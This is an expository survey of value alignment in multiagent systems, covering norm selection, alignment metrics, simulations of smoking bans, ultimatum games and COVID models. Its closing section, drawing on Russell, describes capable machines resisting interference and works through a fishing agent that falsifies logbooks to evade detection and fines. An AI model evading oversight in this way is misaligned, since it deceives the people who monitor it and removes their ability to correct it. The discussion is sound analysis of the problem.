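The Easyrider designers consider one value and a few instruments at a time. With many candidate norms the choice is harder, since some of them conflict or overlap. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, turned it into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Each norm has a variable x, which is 1 if the society adopts the norm and 0 if it doesn't. If norms i and j are incompatible, the constraint

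xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1

rules out adopting both. Similar constraints exclude redundant norms, and another keeps the total cost within a budget. Among the sets that remain, the aim is to find one that represents many of the proposed norms at low cost and supports the values the society prefers. The society doesn't have to rank every pair of values, because the method allows some to be incomparable.

The program accounts only for conflicts that somebody has entered. In an example about an airport border, a norm that lets all passengers cross without doing anything further conflicts with one that obliges all passengers to fill in a form. But the example records no conflict between free crossing and a narrower norm that obliges only local passengers to fill in the form, so the method accepts these two together, even though a local passenger would be told both that she needs no form and that she must complete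 one.

The method also needs to know how far each norm promotes each value. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, first presented at a workshop in 2019, object that the 2018 paper takes this as given. They calculate it from the states that a norm leads to. For a particular person and value, each step from one state to the next receives a number between −1 and +1. A positive number means that the person prefers the later state. The alignment of a norm is the average over all steps on all the paths that are possible under it:

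alignment = sum of the preference changes / number of steps

If a norm produces a single path with changes of +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3, its alignment is the average change, 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. If a rival norm scores 0.05 for the same value, the first is better aligned by 0.15. Real systems have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues randomly sample paths of a fixed length.

They tried the formula on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The table shows the earnings per round under three tax rules.

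| Choices | No tax | Rising tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 3 each | 4 each |
| One defects | 9 for the defector, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Both defect | 3 each | 3 each | 2 each |

The simulation used 20,000 sampled paths of ten rounds each and four interpretations of equality. Under the strictest, which depends only on how equal the players' wealth is, the rising tax was best aligned whenever one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. Under two milder interpretations, which also depend on the player's own earnings, the rules were usually equally aligned. When both players chose at random, the rules were equally aligned under all four interpretations.

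The test shows that the ranking of norms can depend on what people mean by a value, and that an alignment score can be very misleading if agents don't react to the norm. Under the rising tax, players who both cooperate earn 3 each, the same as if both defected, so the norm that scores best on equality removes the reward for cooperating. The simulated players could not respond to this because their habits were fixed in advance. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all steps as equally likely, although norms change which actions people choose, and they leave this problem to future work.

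Because the formula averages changes, it also gives a score of 0 to any norm that changes nothing. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies the formula to a self-driving car. Always driving slowly keeps the car in a safe state and scores 0 for safety, while driving fast when safe scores about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but a norm that kept the car permanently in an unsafe state would also score 0. Designers can therefore use the formula to compare norms from the same starting point, but not to decide whether a system is safe enough. Barez and Torr add that nobody has validated their version empirically and that the method chosen for combining people's preferences can change the result.

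### Two players with different values

Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, let the players' behaviour vary. They used the untaxed game, again with ten rounds, and sampled 10,000 paths. If the players have accumulated wealth a and b, the score for equality after each round is

equality = 1 − 2 × |a − b| / (a + b)

The equality score is 1 when the players have the same wealth and −1 when one has everything. It measures how equal they are after each round, not how much that has changed, so players who stay equal score 1 instead of 0. The score for personal gain depends only on what a player has just earned, rising from −1 for nothing to +1 for 9.

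They then looked for alignment equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can improve its own alignment by changing strategy alone. In the first set of simulations, each player cooperated with a fixed probability. In the second set, the first player could react to earlier rounds, for instance by copying the other's last move ("tit-for-tat"), while the second player still used a fixed probability.

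| First player's value | Second player's value | Equilibrium with fixed probabilities | Equilibrium when the first player reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Both cooperate equally often | Both cooperate |
| Personal gain | Personal gain | Both defect | Both defect |
| Personal gain | Equality | Both defect | Both defect |
| Equality | Personal gain | Both defect | Both cooperate |

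When players can only cooperate or defect with fixed probabilities, a player who values equality ends up defecting against one who cares only about gain, because copying the defector keeps their wealth equal. If both cooperated, the selfish player would do better and the other would do no worse, but neither has a reason to switch alone. If the player who values equality can react to the other's moves, it answers each defection with its own, so the selfish player gains most by cooperating. The outcome therefore depends on which strategies the players can use as well as on their values.

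The first result in the table, Montes and Sierra's claim that any two equal probabilities of cooperating form an equilibrium, seems to be only approximately true. If both players cooperate in 5% of rounds, their choices differ in 9.5% of rounds. If the first player never cooperates and the second still cooperates in 5% of rounds, their choices differ in only 5%. Over ten rounds, the first player keeps their wealth more equal by never cooperating.

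The study also supports conscientious design less directly than its subject suggests, because it varies the players' strategies and values but keeps the rules fixed. Montes and Sierra propose adding taxes, fines and bans to see whether the equilibria shift. That experiment would be the most useful one for an institution's designers, who control the rules but not the players.

### Agreement, observation and a sound platform

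Conscientious design assumes that owner, builder and users can agree on the values, the goals, how to measure and combine them, what the instruments do, and what counts as alignment. Such agreement would be hard to reach between a railway company and the agencies that depend on its ticket sales. Noriega and colleagues reply that the agreement has to cover only one particular system, not values in general. Stakeholders also keep their own values and measures for judging the result, so an agency that loses money can still record that it finds the ticket machines unacceptable.

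The procedure for resolving disagreement is less reassuring, because a service can pass without improving. If an assessment is unsatisfactory, the 2022 paper advises designers to go back through the earlier steps. It suggests that they can usually reach a compromise by changing how they combine the scores, simplifying the measurements or relaxing the thresholds. Suppose passengers lower their threshold for late purchases from 10% to 5%. The original service, with 6%, then passes unchanged. This may be a fair compromise if the machines are too expensive, but the final score doesn't show whether the service improved or the standard dropped. The owner makes the final decision, so the other stakeholders will probably be the ones who relax their thresholds.

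The 2021 paper uses the online game League of Legends to show what can happen without agreement. To deal with abusive players, the company first used a jury of selected players and then an automated system, which critics found opaque. It later let teammates reward each other for good behaviour, but critics still objected that the company alone decided what counted as honourable. Noriega and colleagues conclude that some stakeholders had no part in deciding how to assess the value of fun. Their method would include the players, but it gives a formal say only to owners, builders and users. In Easyrider, residents of the towns along the line are indirect stakeholders and take no part in the decisions.

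The method also assumes that values are reflected in observable facts. The objective stance covers people's answers as well as their purchases, since an institution can observe both. Easyrider, for example, uses a poll to measure whether passengers know about the environmental benefits of trains. But a measure can improve even when the value it represents is no better served. If early sales in the earlier example fell from 940 to 500 because the website kept crashing, the 60 late tickets would make up 10.7% of sales and meet the threshold, although no passenger would have gained any flexibility. Designers could add a measure of failed purchases once they noticed the problem, and repeated revision of this kind is part of the method, but the method gives them no way to identify the missing fact in advance.

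All the measurements also depend on the platform's integrity, which requires that data cannot be corrupted and that nothing enters or leaves the institution except through its interfaces. If the software loses requests for refunds, the log will show fewer dissatisfied passengers than there are. The builder is responsible for integrity and the owner for monitoring, so the stakeholders with the most to lose from an unfavorable assessment also produce the evidence for it. An outside auditor would help, though the basic design doesn't include one.

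So far the method is supported by examples. Easyrider's designers call it a "toy example", and they use two existing services, Uber and League of Legends, as illustrations. They say their experience shows the approach is practical, but none of the three papers reports measurements from a system built with it. They describe the heuristics as work in progress and have not yet explored whether these apply to other kinds of AI. The 2023 paper concentrates on an institution's governance and only briefly mentions the ethical decisions of individual agents.

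### Societies with several value systems

Recent work on learning values relaxes part of the requirement for agreement. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) represents a society by several value systems, each shared by a group of agents, instead of averaging everyone into one. Agents compare pairs of behaviours, indicating which they prefer overall and which serves each value better. From these comparisons, an algorithm learns a common scoring of behaviour for each value, groups agents who give the values similar weights, and learns how a program should act for each group.

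They tested the algorithm on simulated agents in two artificial settings. In one, 15 firefighters held five value systems that gave different weights to professionalism and to saving lives at all costs. The algorithm found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. On comparisons left out of training, the value system of an agent's group matched the agent's own preference about 97% of the time. In the other setting, 28 agents with 14 value systems weighed achievement, safety and comfort in driving a car. The algorithm found four to six groups, whose value systems matched the agents' preferences about 91% of the time. It was least accurate on what comfort meant, at about 75%.

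For Easyrider, learning such groups could show that commuters care mostly about flexibility and tourists about low fares. A single average would describe neither group. The railway would still have to choose one purchase deadline for everybody.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also keep one form of consensus, assuming that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them. They consider this realistic in fields such as medicine, and built it into the test by giving all the simulated agents the same underlying scores for each value. The assumption fits two fishermen who weigh income and waste differently, but not the buyers at Blanes who both want a fair auction, when one takes "fair" to mean equal time to bid and the other equal chances of winning.

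## What simulations show about values, culture and compliance

The simulated drivers and firefighters in these tests acted on values because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had programmed them to. People may act for other reasons. A customer who puts out her cigarette when a smoking ban takes effect in her café may care about other people's health, be copying the people at the next table, or fear a fine. We can't tell which from her compliance alone, just as we can't with the buyers who pay at Blanes.

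One way to separate the motives is agent-based social simulation, in which a modeller builds artificial populations that differ only in how their members decide, and sees which population behaves most like real people. She gives each agent characteristics, such as a liking for tobacco, and a rule for choosing actions. She also defines a setting, such as a café where customers can see each other smoke. In each round, the agents act and respond to what the others did in the round before. Some characteristics and choices are random, so she runs the program many times and averages the results. The results show patterns she did not program directly, such as how many people still smoke in the café a month after the ban.

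Some characteristics are numbers that nobody has measured. To calibrate the model, the modeller tries many settings and keeps the ones whose results come closest to data about people. To validate it, she compares its results with data she did not use for calibration. A café model calibrated on Italian bars would pass such a test if it also predicted how much people smoke in Portuguese ones. The simulations of gossip and the prisoner's dilemma had no data on people to match, so they could show only that a mechanism works in principle.

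### From surveys to parameters

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz used surveys to identify ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Someone who cares a lot about achievement, for example, tends to care less about benevolence. People differ in how much each value matters to them, but *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) reports that researchers have found this pattern of relations between the values in 82 nations.

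*Simulations with Values* turns the circle into numbers by assigning the shortest distance to neighbouring values and the longest to opposite ones. If the ten values are evenly spaced, the distances run from one step to five, and a model can rule out agents who give top importance to two values five steps apart. Such constraints leave the modeller far less freedom to fit the data during calibration than ten unrelated weights would.

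The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed cultural dimensions to describe countries rather than individuals, basing them on a survey of IBM employees around the world in the early 1970s, according to Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology. Each country gets scores from 0 to 100 on dimensions such as individualism and power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. In *Linking norms and culture*, Mc Breen, Di Tosto and colleagues connect these scores to behaviour through "metanorms", general rules about what is appropriate in a kind of relationship. A model of a country with high power distance might include a metanorm that agents should defer to their elders, from which a norm against asking an old man to put out his cigarette could develop.

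Surveyed values are a poor guide to what a particular person will do. Mercuur and colleagues cite a review of environmental psychology that found a consistent but weak link between values and actions. Norms are also weak predictors. In a meta-analysis that Mercuur and colleagues cite, people's beliefs about what others expected of them explained 34% of the variation in their intentions, and intentions explain about half of the variation in behaviour. If norms affect behaviour only through intentions, they explain about 17% of the variation in behaviour. These findings give no reason to prefer norms to values, but they count against using either to predict one person's behaviour. Modellers usually want to predict the average behaviour of a population, which is easier.

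### One law, twelve populations

Dechesne, Di Tosto and colleagues (2013), in *No smoking here*, used two simulations to study how a society's values affect its response to a smoking ban. Dechesne and Dignum (2011), in *No Smoking Here*, had already described a simple version, set in a café. It has three types of agent:

- Lawful agents do whatever the law prescribes.
- Social agents do what most people in the café prefer.
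- Private agents follow their own judgement.

Each agent also has a private attitude to smoking, with an even chance of being for or against it. Dechesne and Dignum introduced the ban in 12 populations with different shares of the three types. When most agents were lawful, the café did well, because non-smokers could count on clean air and came more often. When most agents were social, the café typically lost customers.

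An example with ten invented customers shows how this happens. If six are lawful, three social and one private, the ban turns the six lawful agents against smoking. The social agents follow this majority, so at least nine of the ten are against it. If instead three are lawful, six social and one private, the lawful agents are outnumbered, and the social agents carry on as before if most people in the room were smoking before the ban. Lawful agents then leave because people are breaking the law, and non-smokers leave because of the smoke, so smokers become an even larger majority of those who stay.

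The model shows that one law can have opposite effects in two societies with the same taste for tobacco. This is not evidence that real societies differ in this way, because lawful agents obey by definition and a population full of them was bound to comply. The model's "values" are also much narrower than Schwartz's, since they are only a preference for law, custom or personal judgement. The 2013 paper counted the agents who supported smoking in the café, whether or not they smoked, so it did not measure compliance directly.

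Dechesne and Dignum hoped to validate the model by comparing Ireland with the Netherlands, but found the comparison inconclusive because the laws differed. Ireland banned smoking in cafés completely, while Dutch cafés could set up separate smoking areas without service.

Better data came from SEMIRA, a two-year project on smoking bans in the Netherlands, Portugal and Italy. *Simulating the Emergent Impact of Regulations Across cultures* cites a 2009 survey in which 87% of Dutch respondents had seen someone smoking inside a bar, compared with 39% in Portugal and 13% in Italy. Support for a ban before it came into force had been lowest in the Netherlands and highest in Italy. The Dutch were slightly more aware than the others of the dangers of passive smoking, so ignorance does not explain their figure. However, with only three countries, the rankings for support and smoking would be exactly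 opposite by chance one time in six, and an opinion about a smoking ban is not the same as a deeper cultural value.

Self-interest and weak enforcement also account for much of the noncompliance, without reference to national culture. The University of Groningen (2016) reports research by the sociologist of law Willem Bantema, who found that most Dutch pub owners obeyed the ban at first. Opposition grew when they saw that enforcement was limited and the law inconsistent. Pubs that kept the ban then faced unfair competition from those that did not, and more of them, especially small ones, began to break it. LSE's *How small bars resist smoking bans in the Netherlands* adds that owners of small bars expected economic hardship, but also argued that the ban would destroy the bars' function in the community. Self-interest and weak enforcement also explain why compliance fell over time while the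 culture presumably stayed the same.

Dechesne and colleagues explain the Dutch case using two of Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The Dutch have a low masculinity score, which Hofstede associates with cooperation, so legislators expected smokers to comply for the sake of the bar owner, who would have to pay the fine. The Dutch also score high on individualism, which would explain why smokers resisted. This kind of explanation is too flexible, because it could have explained obedience just as well.

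National scores also hide differences within a country. Two countries could both score 50 for individualism, one because everybody is moderate and the other because half the people score 10 and half score 90. In the second country, smokers and non-smokers might end up in different bars. Dechesne and Dignum address this well by representing a culture as a mixture of agent types rather than as one average person, but they had no established way to work out the mixture from Hofstede's scores.

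SEMIRA's researchers also built a model called BanBar, whose agents have a fuller set of motives. Each agent has four drives: a need for nicotine, a limited tolerance of other people's smoke, a wish to belong and a wish for comfort. A smoker can smoke inside the bar and risk a reproach, or go outside and be less comfortable. Agents settle such conflicts using four values (health, hedonism, individualism and equality), which two artificial cultures rank differently. The team found that changing the agents' motives could significantly change how the whole group behaved.

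In a second SEMIRA model, based on norms, agents judged how important the smoking ban was from how many people broke it and how often anyone objected. Running both models on the same survey data would have directly tested whether values explain compliance better than norms do. As of SEMIRA's 2012 report, its researchers planned to base the agents on culture theory and the survey data but had not yet done so.

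### Values that change in urgency

The café agents have fixed priorities, but people with stable values still choose differently from one day to the next. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can also vary its choices while its values stay stable. The example is a care robot that chooses dinner for an elderly person. It can serve toast, a frozen meal, or pizza from a local firm or a cheaper, less sustainable multinational. The relevant values include the person's health and wealth, sustainability, and following the person's wishes.

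Each value has a target level and a current level, which falls over time if nothing is done to promote the value. The robot calculates the importance of a value as

importance = salience × f(target − current level)

where salience is how much the value matters for the task at hand, and f is a function that the designer chooses. Suppose that f is simply the gap, both saliences are 1 and both targets are 50. After a week of healthy dinners, health stands at 48 and the user's wishes at 20, so their importances are 2 and 30. In the paper's figures, pizza adds 20 to the user's wishes and takes 5 from health, so it does well tonight. After several evenings of pizza, the gaps may reverse and favour the frozen meal, which adds 10 to health.

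The same values guide the smaller decisions within a plan. In good weather, walking to the local pizzeria adds 4 to health, but driving does not. The robot can serve an unhealthy dinner and still take health into account when deciding how to fetch it. A rule such as "always serve the healthiest meal" would not allow this, and a programmer would need many rules to get the same behaviour. Cranefield and colleagues also argue that a user can predict a robot's behaviour more easily from a few values than from a long list of rules.

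These are good reasons to use values in a design, but they are not evidence about how people choose dinner, because the numbers come from an invented scenario. The formula would be almost too flexible as an explanation of human behaviour, since a modeller who could adjust the targets, the saliences, the rate of decay and f could reproduce nearly any sequence of meals. Cranefield and colleagues make a more modest claim about people. They accept that many decisions follow norms and long-term goals, and suggest that values often influence these decisions indirectly, through the choice of norms and goals.

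A robot that serves a real person also has to find out that person's priorities. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) addresses how to estimate them.

### Values, norms and self-interest in one experiment

Mercuur and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the ultimatum game. Two players have 1,000 points to divide. The proposer demands a share, and the responder either accepts what is left or rejects the deal, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people have rejected offers as high as 40% of the total. The researchers compared 5,950 demands and replies from five earlier studies with the behaviour of simulated groups of 16 proposers and 16 responders.

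The self-interested agents learn from experience. Each keeps a score for every possible demand or acceptance limit, in steps of 100, and adds its earnings to the score of the option it used. The higher an option's score, the more likely the agent is to choose it. Such a responder could in principle learn that rejecting low offers increases its later earnings.

The agents with values care about wealth and fairness. For a player who receives r points, the two values have the scores

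wealth = r / 1,000

fairness = 1 − |500 − r| / 500

and the agent's utility is

utility = −(importance of wealth / wealth) − (importance of fairness / fairness)

The paper also adds a constant to each denominator, which the following figures leave out. For an agent that gives both values an importance of 1, the utility is −3.00 for a demand of 500, −2.92 for 600 and −3.10 for 700. The best demand is about 586. Since wealth and fairness are opposed in Schwartz's system, Mercuur and colleagues assume that raising the importance of one lowers the importance of the other by the same amount. A responder compares the utility of the offer with that of a rejection, which is treated as perfectly fair but worth no money.

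The agents with norms do what they think others expect. A responder accepts any demand up to the average of those it has seen. A proposer demands the average of the lowest demand that anyone has rejected and the highest that anyone has accepted. If these are 600 and 500, it demands 550.

The table compares people's first-round play with the simulated agents' behaviour once it had settled down.

| Players | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Share of demands accepted |
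|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Self-interested learners | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Agents with values | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Agents with norms | 494 | 178 | 50% |

Only the agents with values had both an average demand and an acceptance rate within the 95% confidence intervals. The self-interested learners made realistic demands on average, but only because responders rejected 40% of them. People made similar demands but rejected far fewer.

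Calibration explains part of the apparent advantage of agents with values. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations of two parameters (the average difference in importance between wealth and fairness, and how much that difference varied among agents) and kept the one that came closest to people's average demand and acceptance rate. Two adjustable numbers can often reproduce two averages, so these matches are weak evidence. The self-interested model had only one parameter to adjust. The standard deviation of the demands is a better test because it was not one of the two targets. The agents with values also came closest to people on this measure, but the researchers had chosen the form of the utility function partly because it would produce a humanlike distribution of demands.

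The comparison also puts norms at a disadvantage, because if every responder rejects demands above the average it has seen, about half of all demands will fail almost automatically. People who follow a norm of fair division may accept a wider range of demands. Mercuur and colleagues suggest also testing norms about what a proposer may demand, in addition to norms about what it should demand. Until someone does, the result counts only against their version of a norm.

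Over ten rounds, the agents with values matched people less well because they never change their behaviour, while people's demands rose slightly and their acceptance rate fell and then recovered. Agents with norms reproduced the rise in demands but accepted too few of them. Mixed groups did best. In one with 10 agents following norms and 22 following values, most results fell within the confidence intervals. No mixture matched people completely. Proposers' behaviour fitted best when most agents followed norms, but responders' did when most followed values. The self-interested learners did not match people's averages but showed some of the ups and downs that the mixed groups lacked.

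Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep behaviour stable while norms let it change, sometimes bringing it closer to what people do and sometimes taking it further away. This is a plausible reading of their results, though it partly restates how they built the agents, since only the norms could change with experience. To address the problem of adjustable parameters, they suggest checking the fitted numbers against independent evidence. Surveys could show whether wealth and fairness matter to people in the fitted proportions, and interviews could show how many players follow norms. In the best-fitting version, the average agent gives fairness an importance of 1.275 and wealth 0.725. If a survey of the players found the reverse, the model would be wrong even if it fitted their play well.

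### A pandemic in which people have needs

Laboratory games have low stakes and fixed rules, but in 2020 Frank Dignum and others applied a similar approach to the COVID-19 pandemic, in a model called ASSOCC (Agent-based Social Simulation of the Coronavirus Crisis). *Analysing the Combined Health, Social and Economic Impacts of the Corovanvirus Pandemic* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2020) argued that good models of how the virus spreads do not translate directly into government decisions, such as whether to keep schools open. ASSOCC's agents go to work, buy food and meet friends because they have needs to satisfy, and the virus spreads where they gather. They also want to conform with their friends. A simple economic model tracks money flowing between people and businesses.

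These needs affect compliance. An agent under lockdown still wants company and may run short of money, so its reasons to break the rules grow as the lockdown continues. A model that assumes a constant 80% compliance can't represent this change. The team also planned to include national differences, and Delta reports that Amineh Ghorbani's task was to add Hofstede's scores to the model.

Vanhée, Jensen and colleagues (2021) also used ASSOCC in *Deployment and Effects of an App for Tracking and Tracing Contacts*, to simulate how the number of people using a contact-tracing app affected the spread of infection. Such an app warns users who have been near someone with the virus, but only if that person has the app too. If 60% of people use it and mix at random, both people have it in 36% of contacts. If only half of those warned stay at home, the app prevents further contact in at most 18% of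 cases. The figure would be higher if users mostly met other users, as they might in families or groups of friends, and a model with social networks can represent this.

Almagor and Picascia (2020), in *Exploring the effectiveness of a COVID-19 contact tracing app*, built a different model of a city, in which households, friendships, jobs and schools connect the agents. They varied app adoption, testing capacity and the agents' behaviour, and found that an app could substantially reduce infections under some conditions. Much of the disagreement over such apps can therefore come from assumptions about these three factors, which a modeller can vary without deciding whether values influence them.

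In Skeidsvoll (2021), *New simulation tool for covid-19 beats epidemiological models*, an article published by Umeå University, Frank Dignum said that in each scenario the ASSOCC tool had been "more accurate than other models used today". Dignum led the project, so he was judging his own work. Even if ASSOCC was more accurate, this would not show that the agents' motives were the reason, because it differs from standard epidemic models in many other ways. To test the effect of motives, researchers would have to run the model with and without motives and compare both versions with later infection figures. This would be hard to do for the covid-19 pandemic, because governments changed their rules while people were changing their behaviour.

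ASSOCC is more convincing as a way to find side effects before a government acts. If schools close, for instance, a parent may have to stay at home, lose income and ask a grandparent for help. A decision-maker can investigate these risks even if the model's infection figures are wrong.

### Agents that give reasons

Values may also affect compliance through what agents tell each other. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) tests this with agents that justify their actions to others by citing values. It compares a society of these agents with one whose agents share all their information and one whose agents share their rules. The measure, "social experience", combines an agent's own payoff with the reactions of the agents it meets.

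In one set of simulations, half the agents cared more about freedom and half cared more about health, but all of them cared about both. Agents that gave value-based reasons had a much better social experience than those in the other two societies (an effect size above 0.8). However, these mixed priorities led to a worse social experience than the more extreme ones in the main simulations, because an action could serve one value and harm the other. They also made agents more willing to change their minds, since the alternatives were closer in value. The benefit of giving reasons lends some support to Bench-Capon and Modgil's view that designers should explain norms and not just impose them. But these agents were programmed to respond to reasons, and real people, such as smokers in a Dutch bar, may not respond the same way.

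Language models can simulate people who argue in ordinary words. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) placed such agents, with conflicting values and preferences, in a simulated town called Smallville. Conflicts rose sharply at first, and the agents talked about them. In all five runs, they developed norms against smoking indoors and making noise in public, and in favour of tipping after meals. By the end of the second day, every agent had adopted the norms against smoking and noise, and conflicts had almost disappeared.

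No real smoking ban has worked so quickly or completely, which is a reason to doubt that the agents behaved like people. The agents are language models, so they may have learned the norms from training text whose writers already knew that smoking indoors annoys others, rather than working them out from their conflicts. A stricter test would use a norm that the training text is unlikely to contain. Repeating the test with agents that had no stated values would show whether the values made a difference.

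## Whether alignment belongs to a society of agents or to a single agent

Researchers on normative multiagent systems usually look for alignment in a group's rules and the outcomes that follow from them. Researchers who focus on a single agent treat alignment as a fit between one AI system's objective or behaviour and human values. Both groups use the term "value alignment", so the difference is easy to miss. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found the definitions diverse and often shallow. Some papers define alignment as coordinating the objective functions of people and machines. Serramia and colleagues, whose program selects norms for a society, define it through preferences among norms, which McKinlay and colleagues thought far removed from the other definitions.

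McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. This definition is compatible both with the view that alignment belongs to a society of agents and with the view that it belongs to a single agent. Their review can't show which view is more common, because they favoured papers on implementation over papers on governance when they chose 85 for full analysis.

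### Ten agents and one fishing ground

An example with invented figures shows why the choice matters. Ten boats fish the same ground, and each has a software agent that decides how much to catch. An extra catch brings the boat's owner 3, but it leaves fewer fish for later, so each of the ten owners loses 0.5. An agent that takes the extra catch therefore gains its owner a net 2.5.

| Boats that take the extra catch | Result for each owner whose boat takes it | Result for each other owner |
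|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | −2 | – |

An agent leaves its owner 2.5 better off by taking the catch, whatever the other boats do. If all ten agents reason this way, every owner ends at −2, whereas each would have had 0 if all had held back. An engineer who examined any one agent would find that it did exactly what its owner wanted.

The port can respond with a rule, such as a fine of 3 for each extra catch it detects. If it detects a proportion p of extra catches, an agent that breaks the rule gains 2.5 and loses 3p on average, so the fine deters it only if p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. If the port detects nine extra catches in ten, the average fine is 2.70, so all the agents hold back, although their aims have not changed, and the owners end at 0.

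If the port detects only eight in ten, the average fine is 2.40 and all ten agents take the catch. Each owner then ends at −4.4, which is worse than having no rule. If the port shared the fines equally among the owners, each would get back a tenth of his own fine, and the detection threshold would rise to about 0.93. If the port instead kept the fines and raised each to 10, the threshold would fall to 0.25.

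Someone could also change the agents. An extra catch reduces the other nine owners' payoffs by 4.5 in total, so an agent that gives their losses more than 5/9 of the weight it gives its owner's gain would hold back without any fine. But its owner would gain 2.5 by replacing it with an agent loyal only to him, and nobody can stop him in an open system. Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws faced the same problem.

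### Ethics in the large

Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, make the general case for starting with the society. They call the study of one agent's decisions "ethics in the small" and think it has produced few useful research questions. They instead study the sociotechnical system, which includes people and organisations, the agents that act for them, the technical infrastructure, and the norms that connect them. One of their examples is Jean Valjean, who steals bread to feed his sister's family in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. They pass no judgement on him and blame the society that left him with only bad choices.

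They define a system as ethical at a given time, with respect to given values, if and only if its outcomes then align with those values. Obeying the rules is therefore not enough to make a system ethical. In their example of driverless cars, a manufacturer might listen to passengers' conversations to choose advertisements for them. This would break none of the listed norms, but it would conflict with the passengers' privacy. A system can also stop being ethical even if its agents do not change. If the port cut its inspection budget and detection fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the same ten agents would start to overfish.

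Chopra and Singh use a story about mortgages, adapted from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, to show what a society can do about an agent that nobody understands. A finance company's algorithm uses no information about race, yet it turns down creditworthy black applicants. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took this as a reason to make algorithms transparent and predictable. Chopra and Singh focus on the regulator, which calls the company to account, finds that it broke no lending norm and was not negligent, and clears it. The regulator can then rewrite the norms to close the loophole and require lenders to report outcomes every quarter. The company must change its algorithm or risk breaking the new norms.

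The story is a good argument for being able to change the rules, since the regulator never has to work out what happens inside the algorithm. But relying on outcomes means the regulator acts only after applicants have lost out on loans, which is acceptable only if somebody can repair the harm or prevent it from growing.

Chopra and Singh would object to the port's fine because it treats accountability as an expected penalty. They give the example of a nurse who may not give a patient a controlled drug without a prescription. If the rule only threatens his bonus, he owes nobody an explanation once he has lost it. They want him to answer for what he did even when punishment is unlikely, and he may earn praise if he broke the rule to save a dying patient. At the port, a hearing could excuse a boat whose net had filled by accident. This is fairer than an automatic fine, but it won't deter an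 owner who doesn't mind explaining himself, so the port still needs p to be high enough.

Conflicts between people's values are another reason to start with the society. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) describe ethics as "inherently a multiagent concern", because it combines one party's concern for another with a notion of justice. They point out that an agent may carry out a good instruction poorly or a bad one effectively, so the system around it needs social and technical controls.

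They also separate an agent's "ethical posture", meaning how it responds to the values of the people it affects, from the posture of the whole system. Suppose the port must choose between two quota plans. The first gives each of the ten owners a profit of 1. The second gives the owners of the three largest boats 5 each and the other owners nothing. A utilitarian system would choose the second plan because its total profit is 15 rather than 10, while an egalitarian system would choose the first. Every agent could serve its owner perfectly under either plan, so perfecting the agents would not determine which plan to choose.

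Murukannaiah and colleagues also address the individual agent. They want agents that consider everyone their actions affect, and suggest one that accumulates "guilt" when it acts against other people's values. This would work much like the weight of 5/9 in the fishing example. An agent also has to learn what its own user values. Murukannaiah and colleagues doubt that a survey would help, citing evidence that people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas do not predict what they do in real ones. The society-level programme therefore has to solve a single-agent problem. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) continued this line of work in *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, calling for consistent responses to dilemmas that involve several users.

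### A capable agent among rules

The fishing agents respond to the fine as the port intends, but a more capable agent may find other responses. Stuart Russell has made the best-known case for starting with the machine's objective. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people specify an objective and a machine pursues it. Outside a laboratory or a board game, people can almost never specify their objectives completely and correctly. A more capable machine pursues whatever objective people specified more effectively, and it may take steps in advance to prevent obstruction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists acquiring resources and defending against interference among these steps. The argument does not assume that machines become conscious or develop their own aims.

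Rules do not remove the danger if the objective stays the same. A reply in the online discussion *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* argues that a machine built to maximise something will treat any rule that restricts it as an obstacle to overcome.

Suppose the port detects nine extra catches in ten, and one agent finds that it can reduce this to five in ten by spending 0.5 on a false logbook. It gains 2.5, pays an average of 1.5 in fines and spends 0.5 on the logbook, for a net gain of 0.5. The port can make the scheme unprofitable again by doubling the fine to 6. But if a better agent then reduces detection to two in ten for the same cost, it makes a net gain of 0.8 despite the higher fine. If an agent could avoid detection altogether, no fine would deter it.

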